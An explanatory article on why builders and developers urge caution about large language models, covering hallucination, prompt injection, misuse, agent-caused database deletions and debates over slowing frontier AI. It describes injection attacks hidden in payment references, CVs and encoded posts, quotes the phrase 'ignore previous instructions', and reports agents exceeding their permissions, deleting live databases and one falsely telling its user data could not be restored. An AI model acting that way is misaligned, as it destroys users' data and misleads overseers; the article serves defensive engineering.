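# Caution about large language models among the people who build with them

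## What caution means, and who is being asked to show it

A large language model is a computer system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can write, answer questions, produce code and call other software. An industry now builds products on these models, such as customer-service assistants, coding tools and programs that summarise contracts. Many practitioners (people who train models or build with them for a living) urge caution about the technology they sell, but they mean different things by it and may agree on very little. One engineer means that a support chatbot should not be able to issue refunds, while another means that nobody should train a more capable model until researchers know how to keep it under control.

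### From a model to a product

A large language model is trained by repeatedly guessing the next word in a passage. For each guess, the model computes a probability for every word that might come next. The training software then compares the guess with the word the writer used and adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make that word slightly more probable. (In practice the unit is often a piece of a word.) OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2, an early model, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To produce new text, the software picks a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the calculation. Today's models are also trained on examples and ratings of good answers, so that they answer a question instead of following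 it with another one.

Two of the builders' complaints come from the way models generate text. The process usually involves some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. The prediction step also doesn't check text against the world, so a model can produce a false statement in the same confident prose as a true one. Practitioners call such a false statement a hallucination. GPT-2, for example, sometimes described fires burning under water.

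Suppose a furniture retailer wants an assistant for its website. It will almost certainly rent a model and send it text over an API, which lets one program call another. The text includes the retailer's instructions ("answer only questions about orders"), the customer's message, data such as the order history and returns policy, and a list of tools, such as a function that tracks a parcel. The model sends text back. If that text is a request to use a tool, the retailer's software runs the tool and returns the result to the model.

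All of these parts reach the model as text, with no reliable separation between them. The model may therefore follow a sentence in a customer's uploaded document as if the retailer had written it. This is called prompt injection. In misuse, by contrast, the model works as intended, but a person deliberately uses it to do harm, such as writing a fraudulent email.

The product becomes an agent when the retailer gives the model tools and a goal, and lets it choose and carry out several steps by itself. To clear a backlog of complaints, for example, the agent might read each one, look up the order, issue a refund and write to the customer. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, catalogued 30 widely used agents. To be included, a system had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own in pursuit of a broad goal, be able to change things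 on a computer as well as read them, and handle loosely specified tasks. Staufer and colleagues point out that a chatbot often does harm when a person acts on its output, whereas an agent can do harm directly. Somebody may still query the retailer's chatbot when it misstates the returns policy, but if the agent refunds the wrong order, the money is gone before anyone reads the log.

### Developers and builders

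The retailer in this example is a product builder, meaning a person or team that makes a product or internal tool on top of a model, usually one that somebody else trained. The organisation that trained the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a model developer. The two have access to different information and can control different things.

| | Model developer | Product builder |
|---|---|---|
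| Can observe | The training data, the model's internal workings, tests before release, patterns of misuse across customers | Its own instructions, data and tools, its own users' conversations, what happens after the model responds |
| Can change | The training, the safeguards that come with the model, who gets access, whether to release it at all | The instructions, which data and tools the model gets, which actions need a person's approval, which model to rent, whether to launch |
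| Usually cannot | Know what a given customer has connected the model to, or what a mistake would cost there | Inspect or retrain a rented model, or stop its developer from altering it |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, assigns much of the responsibility to the developer. He argues that whether criminals can use a model for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developer installs and how the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can look inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. A furniture retailer using the model can do none of this. It may not even know which version it is running, because a model can change behind the API, as *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* (David C, 2023), written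 for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns. But however careful Anthropic is, the retailer could still give its assistant an unlimited refund tool without realizing it.

The two roles overlap somewhat. OpenAI and Anthropic are also builders when they sell finished products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code. Some developers publish their models' parameters, and a builder who downloads them can retrain the model and takes on part of the developer's job. But most builders rent their models, and from very few suppliers. Nearly all of the 30 agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a decision at one of the three companies that make them affects many products.

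Outsiders can see little of what either party has done about safety. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries in the index, and only four of the agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. These figures measure only what companies disclosed. Some companies may well have run tests without publishing the results, but unpublished results don't help a customer choose between two agents.

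### Three things people call caution

The most ordinary kind of caution is to limit what a product may do. The retailer caps refunds at £50 or has a staff member approve each one. The builder can do this without anyone else's agreement, though it makes the product somewhat less convenient.

A developer can also delay or withhold the release of a model it has trained. It may keep studying the model or using it in-house while the public waits or only selected partners get access. The developer loses revenue as a result, and perhaps reputation.

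Slowing the development of more capable models is a much larger request, because the developer must delay gaining the capability itself. A single company that slows down may fall behind, so people who propose this usually demand that its rivals slow down too.

People combine these kinds of caution in different ways. In *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, the trade publication PYMNTS asked executives about the slowdown proposals of September 2026. Minyang Jiang, chief strategy officer at the lender Credibly, doubted that slowing down made competitive sense, because companies that did so would lose ground to those that didn't. But she was also concerned about the technology, and pointed to agents that had attacked systems nobody asked them to attack. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the software company Savvi AI, said that slowing development would not slow adoption, since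 most business customers do not use the newest models. If she is right, a builder could support a slowdown with almost no effect on its current product, or oppose one and still have good reason to restrict what its agents can access.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains models, suggested a different kind of caution. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but said that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Doing so would help prevent some misuse by customers, but it would do much less to address worries about what a model might do inside the laboratory that trained it.

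### How soon, and how large

The kind of caution a person favours depends a good deal on the harm they have in mind. Product risk is harm that people expect a particular deployed product to do to its users, its owner or third parties, now or within a few years. Long-run risk is harm that people expect mainly from later, more capable systems. It includes loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. Its most extreme form is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

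How soon a harm comes and how large it is are separate questions, though much of the public argument sets small, soon harms against large, distant ones. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that researchers used "near-term" and "long-term" to cover four things: how advanced the AI systems are, how far off the effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. They give a case where this derailed a debate. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Bostrom's claim was about the size of the harm and, as two of his defenders replied, had never assumed that such systems were close.

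Large harms can also come soon. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the likelihood of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if business went on as usual. They gave a mean of 21.5 per cent for AI capabilities that could do mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems (ones whose behaviour departs from what people intend) or malfunction. They gave 12.8 per cent for false or misleading information, a category that resembles builders' everyday complaint about hallucination. These are opinions, and the interval around the second figure runs from about 9 to 18 per cent, so the decimals deserve little weight. Still, a sizeable group of specialists evidently thinks very large harms could come within a few years. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports a similar warning from Amodei, that swarms of agents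 might take over the internet within six to twelve months without better safeguards.

A catastrophe need not be existential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves that term for extinction, a collapse from which no viable civilisation could recover, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future, even if people stay alive and prosperous. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption does not establish that it could cause any of these. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds both critics and proponents of the extinction argument using "catastrophic", "existential" and similar terms as if they were synonyms.

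An unlikely harm may deserve as much worry as a likely one if it is bad enough. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) concentrates on loss of control because it could lead to extinction, while acknowledging that opinions on its probability vary. Much of the disagreement among practitioners is about whether to accept this reasoning, and whether it is useful to someone building a support chatbot.

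### From GPT-2 to agents

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version of the model. It feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It did not suggest that the model itself might get out of human control. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that academic researchers in the field mostly disapproved, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was after publicity.

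OpenAI then began a staged release, publishing successively larger versions of the model and using the intervals to see what people did with them. It released a version with 345 million parameters in May and, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, had reached 774 million by August. The full model came out in November. By then, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to generate propaganda, but the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The last step up in size added little to the credibility of the model's text, which readers in a survey rated at 6.91 out of 10 for the full model and 6.72 for the next size down.

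It is hard to say who won that argument. The absence of visible misuse fits both the critics' view that the model was never dangerous and OpenAI's view that the delay gave people time to prepare. OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat. Larger models had also appeared since August, which suggests that one developer's restraint can achieve little when others are close behind.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, caution about language models became a question for everyone building a product, not just a handful of laboratories. By August 2023, David C was describing services for both staff and customers that had language models built into them.

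On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The letter asked only for slower development. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the organisers did not want a ban on AI research in general or on systems already on the market, although they also found present harms such as discrimination and misinformation deeply concerning. Our furniture retailer could have signed the letter and kept running its assistant on GPT-4. The pause never happened, as MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023)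 noted that September.

A second statement followed on 30 May 2023, a single sentence from another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety. Its signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to Roose (2023), *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta's leaders had not signed.

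The sentence names a priority but proposes no measures, so a developer could sign it and keep training models. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed it, having criticised the March letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", as Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) pointed out. Amodei also signed, though he later said, in Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, that he did not think at the time that slowing down made much sense. Someone can consistently believe that a technology might end in extinction and that a halt this year, at this level of capability, would achieve little, though a cynic will note that this view was also convenient for the head of an AI company.

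Of the 30 agents in the index, 24 launched or gained major new powers to act in 2024 and 2025. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62 per cent of respondents said that their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. That September, Amodei called for the slowdown he had earlier thought pointless (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). By late November such calls were growing more urgent, Kahn reported (*OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, 2026).

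Practitioners now hold roughly three positions, and some people hold more than one. The first is that builders should restrict what their products can do, because the output is unpredictable, attackers can override the instructions, and customers can misuse a model that works. The second is that builders should direct their caution at harms they can observe and act on, rather than at extinction. The third is that more capable systems could escape human control, so developers, more than anyone else, should hold models back or slow down, however well today's products behave.

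## The case for caution about the product

A builder can want tight limits on a language model without holding any view about human extinction. In 2023 David C compared the models to software "in beta". He wrote that a sensible company might use such software but might not let it make transactions on a customer's behalf, and he hoped the company wouldn't fully trust it yet.

Models have become far more capable since then, and some companies now let them move money. People who take this view mostly agree that models are useful, and many sell products built on one. They argue that a model behaves differently from the other components a software team buys, so the team has to design the rest of the product around the model's faults.

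### Variable output

Suppose a customer asks the furniture retailer's assistant whether she can return a sofa after 40 days. The model has produced the word "You" and now gives, say, a 60 per cent probability to "can", 30 per cent to "cannot" and the rest to other words. The software picks the next word at random in those proportions, so about three replies in ten begin "You cannot". The rest of the reply will probably justify that opening, so one early random choice can determine the whole answer.

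The builder can remove most of the randomness by having the software always take the most probable word. But the model computes its probabilities from all the text before that word, including the customer's phrasing. If a second customer asks what both would consider the same question, but types "sofa nearly 6 weeks old, refund??", the probabilities change, and "cannot" may now be the most probable word.

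A language model can give different answers to the same question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. When asked over ten trials how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model answered 2 or 3 instead of 1, and two rival models did about as badly, with answers as high as 7. These models were from the spring of 2025, and newer ones may well count the letters correctly, so the example is a poor guide to what models can do today. But it does show why one good answer in a demonstration is poor evidence that the next will be good.

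Variation in a model's output can be useful, as when a retailer orders 500 product descriptions and wants them to differ. It is a problem when a question has one right answer, but the builder can often have ordinary software make that decision. For example, software can check the order date against the returns policy, and the model can then put the result into words.

### Why a false answer sounds confident

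Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, trace hallucination to two stages of training. They show that the first, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word, would produce errors even if every sentence in the training text were true.

Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier job of recognising them. Take a test set in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors. Sort it using the model's own probabilities: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Some statements will end up in the wrong pile. Kalai and colleagues prove that

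error rate of the model's text ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of possible valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total that the training text gives them. They argue that δ is small after pretraining.

A birthday that never appears in the training text illustrates the formula. There is one right date and there are 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. With no pattern to learn, the model can do no better than spread its probability evenly over the year. Every date then falls just below the threshold, so the true date is rejected along with the false ones, and half the test set is misclassified. The formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 0.003, or about 99.7 per cent, as expected from picking dates at random.

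Facts that appear only once in the training text are almost as hard. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthday questions wrong after pretraining. This is discouraging for builders, because the facts their customers ask about, such as a retailer's policy or a customer's order, are often rare in the training text or absent from it. Putting the policy in the prompt helps a good deal, but Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also applies to models that retrieve documents.

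None of this forces a model to answer. One that always replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but customers would have no use for it. Developers use the later stage of training partly to reduce hallucination, yet it doesn't teach models to say "I don't know" more often. Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring. Most of the tests developers use to compare models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average −0.8 points (0.1 − 0.9), and guessing would beat "I don't know" only when the model was more likely right than wrong. They want the field's leading tests to penalise wrong answers more than admissions of ignorance, since a few extra tests for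 hallucination won't outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

Human preferences make the problem worse. Developers often train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict which answers human raters will like, and then use its scores to adjust the original model. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model learns this preference. A convincing false answer can then score higher than an honest "I'm not sure", so a customer cannot judge from the assistant's tone whether it is right about her sofa.

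Researchers disagree about how far anyone can eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The proof counts any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, presumably including "I don't know", which a builder would much prefer to an invented returns policy. The same review cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well how likely they are to be right. However, that evidence comes from multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, while a furniture shop's customers ask open-ended ones, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* finds that models systematically overestimate their own correctness.

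Kalai and colleagues note that inconsistent answers to related questions help detect hallucination. The retailer could therefore ask the model the same question in several ways and pass the conversation to an employee when the answers disagree. It would have to pay for several answers to each question, and it would miss cases where the model makes the same mistake every time.

### Instructions and data in one stream

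A prompt injection is a failure that somebody causes on purpose, unlike variable or false answers, which are accidents. David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), imagined a bank with an assistant that can answer customers' questions about their finances and also act on their instructions. An attacker sends a customer a transaction request with instructions to the model hidden in the payment reference. When the customer later asks the assistant, "am I spending more this month?", the model reads through her transactions, reaches the attacker's text and follows it, sending her money to the attacker's account. The attack doesn't require her to click on anything suspicious or give away a password.

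Security engineers had seen a similar problem with SQL, a language in which programs send commands to a database. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into one of these commands, the visitor can type a command of his own and the database will run it. Attackers have used this trick, called SQL injection, for nearly 30 years. Programmers prevent it with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database then treats the text as something to store or look up, whatever it contains.

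In December 2025, David C warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the resemblance between the two attacks misleads experienced engineers by suggesting that a similar fix exists. A programmer can keep commands and data apart in a database because the database handles them differently, but a language model makes no such distinction. He gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, where one candidate has hidden a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview.

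Builders can make such attacks harder by marking outside text as data, and model developers can help by training models to prioritise the builder's instructions. Because the technology has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, both methods make a successful attack less likely but don't rule it out. David C is more sceptical of filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", since an attacker can reword the request endlessly. He describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term "confused deputy", which means a program with broad permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them.

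His claim is an experienced engineer's judgement: he thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection properly. So far events have supported his view. In April 2026, *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) described a test at a Dutch online bank that came close to the 2023 scenario. The testers sent a two-cent transfer with instructions in the description, and a customer's routine question about recent transactions triggered the attack. It could make the assistant deliver a convincing, personalised phishing message, which is less direct than theft. The testers' company sells protection against this kind of attack and so has a strong reason to publicise it, but it found the hole in a working product at a bank with over 20 million customers.

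Other people have lost money. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, a report in Russian, describes the theft of about $200,000 in cryptocurrency through Bankrbot, a program that makes payments on instructions it finds in social media posts. The thief published an encoded message, xAI's assistant Grok decoded it in a public reply, and Bankrbot treated the reply as a payment order. The platform's developer said 80 per cent of the money had been returned. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* reports a loss of at least $170,000 from 14 wallets in May 2026. This may be a second theft or a different account of the first.

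### A supplier who can change the part

According to The Insider, Bankr had once blocked its bot from acting on Grok's replies but had not carried the block over to the latest version. Bankr lost this protection even though it controlled both versions, and a builder that rents its model from another company has less control over what changes between versions.

The retailer will have written its instructions by trial and error, adding sentences until the assistant worked as intended. Those instructions suit one model and may stop working when the developer updates that model. David C also warned in 2023 that a start-up then offering a service might not exist in two years, and that a key part of a builder's product might disappear.

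Good engineering reduces the damage. A builder can rerun a set of test conversations whenever the model changes, and write its software to work with other models. Many developers let customers stay on a particular version for a while before retiring it. But a replacement model will have its own quirks, so the retailer must revise and retest its instructions after every switch. If nearly all the widely used agents run on models from three companies, as Staufer and colleagues found, a builder that leaves one supplier has few alternatives.

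Caution about the product can conflict with the caution that people ask of model developers. If a laboratory withdraws a model because it has found something alarming, people worried about loss of control will be relieved, but a retailer that relies on the model will have an outage. A builder that can change models quickly can more easily welcome the withdrawal.

### Customers who mean harm

A model that can write a polite letter about an overdue invoice can also write a fraudulent one, and a model that can help a company find weaknesses in its software can help a thief find them too. Harmful and legitimate requests may look the same because the difference depends on facts that are usually unavailable to the model, such as who owns the computer.

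Anthropic documented two serious cases of misuse in 2025. In its August threat report, the company said a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty targets and had broken into a few. The attackers had divided the work into harmless-looking pieces and claimed to be doing legitimate security testing. The model's hallucinations hindered them, since some of the login details it reported obtaining did not work.

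Developers write such reports about customers they caught, so the reports don't show how much misuse goes unnoticed. The reports also make the developer look vigilant. Still, a company gains little from inventing a story in which criminals use its product successfully, and the cases make it hard to argue that misuse is only hypothetical.

For most builders, the likely offender is someone with an ordinary account. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the NCSC and agencies in the United States, Canada and New Zealand, describes an agent that installs software updates across a company's computers. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying the record of the company's network traffic. The agent has permission to delete the logs, though the insider does not,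 and nothing checks who is asking. At the furniture retailer, the equivalent would be a customer who discovers that the assistant refunds any order whose number he can guess.

### Two deleted databases

The two best-known product failures of this kind involved no attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. The agent could write code, run it and change the live database. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the database, including records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him falsely that he could not restore the data, and he recovered the records when he tried. The lasting damage was mostly his lost time and the harm to Replit's reputation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised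 and said that the company would adopt a precaution that long predates language models, automatically separating development databases from live ones.

The failure at PocketOS did more damage. PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the failure to 24 April 2026. The company was using Cursor, a programming agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent had access to the live systems that PocketOS kept with Railway, a cloud provider. During a routine task it found login details that did not match, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It assumed that the volume belonged only to the test environment, but the volume held the live database,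 and Railway kept the backups there too. Railway's system required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Press accounts differ on how the agent got the power to do this. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) says PocketOS had given the agent a key to Railway. The Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup’s Production Database in 9 Seconds* says the agent searched the company's code and found a key with broad permissions in an unrelated file. The second version is more worrying because it would mean PocketOS had given the agent this power without knowing it.

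The most recent surviving backup was three months old. Jer Crane, the founder, spent hours with customers rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, while some rental companies could find no record of the people who had arrived to collect their cars. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that PocketOS recovered its data two days later, but Jacobs writes that the data added since the old backup was permanently lost, except for what the team could piece together by hand. Both reports depend on Crane's account, as does nearly all the other press coverage of the case.

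Much of the coverage focused on the agent's "confession", a reply to Crane in which it listed the rules it had broken. The reply is weak evidence about what went wrong, because a model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation in the same way that it produces any other text. But the reply, as reproduced by Business Today, does quote one of the agent's standing instructions, which forbade destructive git commands (git is a program that tracks versions of code) unless the user asked for them. As worded, that instruction didn't cover deleting a cloud volume. Even a better-worded instruction would only have been more text in the prompt, with nothing in Railway's system to enforce it.

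Similar reports followed. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026), a Russian report from July, describes how the newer Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database that it had mistaken for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a similar incident at a television production. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, enough to show that the PocketOS incident was not a one-off. However, Cyera sells data security, and its count can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing how many agents worked without incident.

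### Powers whose worst use one could accept

This leads to a design rule that David C stated in 2023. Builders should set up the system so that they would be content with the worst outcome the model's permissions allow. In his later article, he made the test more concrete by saying that if a model can call tools, builders should assume an attacker can get it to call them, and ask what would happen if the attacker could use those tools directly.

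The rule asks the builder to stop estimating how often the model will go wrong, which it can't do very well, and to look at what the model could do, which it can usually find out. The furniture retailer might go through its tools like this:

| Power | Worst use | A version the retailer might accept |
|---|---|---|
| Look up orders | A stranger obtains every customer's address | Only the orders of the customer who has logged in |
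| Issue refunds | Refunds on thousands of orders overnight | Up to £50 per order, once per order, with a daily limit for the whole shop |
| Send email | Fraudulent messages from the shop's own address | Fixed templates, sent only to the address on the order |
| Delete records | Loss of the order history | No such tool |

The daily limit is easy to forget. With a £50 cap on each refund but no limit on the number of refunds, 10,000 refunds could cost £500,000. Tools that look harmless alone can also be dangerous together. An assistant that can read private orders and send free-form email can leak those orders.

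Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce these limits, where the agent can't change them. A model may not follow a line in its prompt such as "never refund more than £50". PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten leading models, and nine got round their users' policies to lift spending caps.

David C passes on a version of the rule from an exchange between two programmers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A company wouldn't let a stranger issue refunds, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to issue them either. David C suggests that the job may be a poor use for a language model if no such arrangement makes the remaining risk tolerable.

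The NCSC has given similar advice on agents. In the joint guidance of May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive material. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task is necessary before automating it. In its own summary, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC recommends giving agents the minimum access for the shortest time, and says an agent isn't ready for deployment if its owner cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does.

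In August, after well-publicised cases of agents acting without authorisation, the NCSC issued interim advice. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises it as isolation, oversight and tight control of access. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the NCSC said organisations should always run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that controls what they can communicate with. It also said organisations should make it easy for outsiders to see whose agent is contacting them, and should be able to halt the agent at once. By then the NCSC was also worried about harm to people who had never chosen to deal with an agent.

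Many practitioners will find the May guidance too strict. According to its own introduction, agents increasingly work in critical infrastructure and defence, which are high-risk settings. An agent that can do nothing harmful often can't do much that is useful, and a programmer whose coding agent must ask before every command soon approves everything without reading it. Critics can also point out that companies already trust employees with powers that could ruin the company if misused, such as a bookkeeper's access to its bank account.

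That comparison has some force, but a dishonest bookkeeper can go to prison. Bookkeepers also don't all become dishonest at once, whereas a trick that works on one copy of an assistant is likely to work on many. The reasonable reading of the rule is that a company may accept quite a bad worst case when the benefit is large, provided it has considered that case and chosen to accept it. PocketOS does not seem to have knowingly accepted the risk that a programming assistant could destroy its customers' bookings.

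A harder problem is that a builder may not know what access it has granted. PocketOS may never have noticed the key in its files, and it relied on a provider that kept the backups with the data. In September 2026 the NCSC advised security teams to rank actions by risk and automate the safest first, which often means having the agent advise a person. But Dave Chismon of the NCSC, quoted in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, said more research was needed on how to prove that a supposedly low-risk action is low-risk. The rule also does less to limit what a model says than what it does. Even an assistant with no tools can make promises to customers, and a Canadian tribunal has held Air Canada to what its chatbot told a passenger.

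### Whether testing is enough

A sceptical engineer could accept every fact above and still think the alarm is overdone, because software has always had bugs. PocketOS kept its backups in the same place as its data, with a provider that would delete both without asking for confirmation, and a tired employee with the wrong script could have done the same damage. Crane himself blamed the systems around the model more than the model. On this view, builders need their existing habits of testing the product, fixing what breaks and testing it again.

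The engineer is right that the remedies are old ideas, such as separate backups and narrow permissions, but the analogy with ordinary software is weaker for testing. A message of 20 words drawn from a vocabulary of only 1,000 can take 10^60 forms. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try. Ordinary programs face endless inputs too, but their testers can group inputs that the program handles in the same way. If a form accepts an order from 30 days ago and rejects one from 31, the tester checks both sides of the line and can be fairly confident about the rest. Nobody knows where those lines are in a language model, and two messages that look equivalent to a tester can produce opposite answers, as in the case of the sofa.

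Randomness adds to the difficulty, because a conversation that went well once may go badly the next time. Testers can use statistics to deal with this. If the retailer runs 1,000 realistic test conversations without a failure, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. For a shop with 100,000 conversations a month, that still allows up to 300 failures a month. The shop may be happy to launch if each failure leads only to an apology and a voucher, but 1,000 clean tests are far too few if a failure could delete the order history. Errors can also accumulate over an agent's many steps.

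The calculation assumes that real conversations resemble the test conversations. This is roughly true for honest customers, so testing is a reasonable way to address variable output and much hallucination. But an attacker looks for a message the testers did not think of, and can keep trying. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, and that their unpredictability makes it hard to assess security risks fully before deployment.

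Builders can use testing to estimate how often an agent will make ordinary mistakes, but the limits on what the agent can do determine how much damage those mistakes can cause. At PocketOS, an agent deleted a volume while trying to fix a login problem. Even if nobody had predicted this in testing, a key that could not delete volumes would have stopped it, and so would a confirmation step that only a person could complete.

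## The case that extinction is the wrong guide for builders

Some critics say that extinction is a poor guide to what builders, or anyone else, should do about AI now. They fall into two groups that agree on little else. Campaigners and academics who study AI's effects on people want more caution about harms that are already happening. Many engineers and executives think ordinary engineering, competition and law can manage the technology. They worry that fear of extinction will lead governments to slow it down or leave it in the hands of a few companies.

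### More caution, about the present

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) is a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions. Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously but reject the way longtermism weighs them. Longtermism is the view that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions, and it counts people who have not been born. Suppose extinction has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would prevent a trillion future lives. The expected loss is then 10 billion lives, more than everyone now alive, and no case of discrimination or surveillance could count for as much. Loi and colleagues also object that this method has no place for rights, because a large enough benefit can outweigh any violation. The 1 per cent also comes from asking experts about something that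 has never happened, so it is not a measurement.

This argument works better against longtermism than against worrying about extinction. Even if we count only people alive today, a 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. So it matters a great deal whether the chance is nearer one in a hundred or one in a billion. Nobody can measure the chance, but that doesn't show it is small.

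Loi and colleagues want organisations to assess how an AI system affects people's rights, and to involve the people affected. They cite their own research on elections in Germany and Switzerland, which found that chatbots' safeguards did not reliably recognise and protect regional candidates. The furniture retailer might ask whether its assistant gives worse answers to customers who write poor English, and what happens to the records of their conversations, since problems there would be less obvious than a deleted database.

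Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, takes a similar view. Daily Sabah reported in June 2026 that she sees the real danger "in the present", in job losses, wider surveillance and growing concentrations of power. A product can contribute to all of these while working as its builder intended. For example, a refund cap limits a retailer's losses when its assistant makes mistakes, but it doesn't help staff who lose their jobs because the assistant works well.

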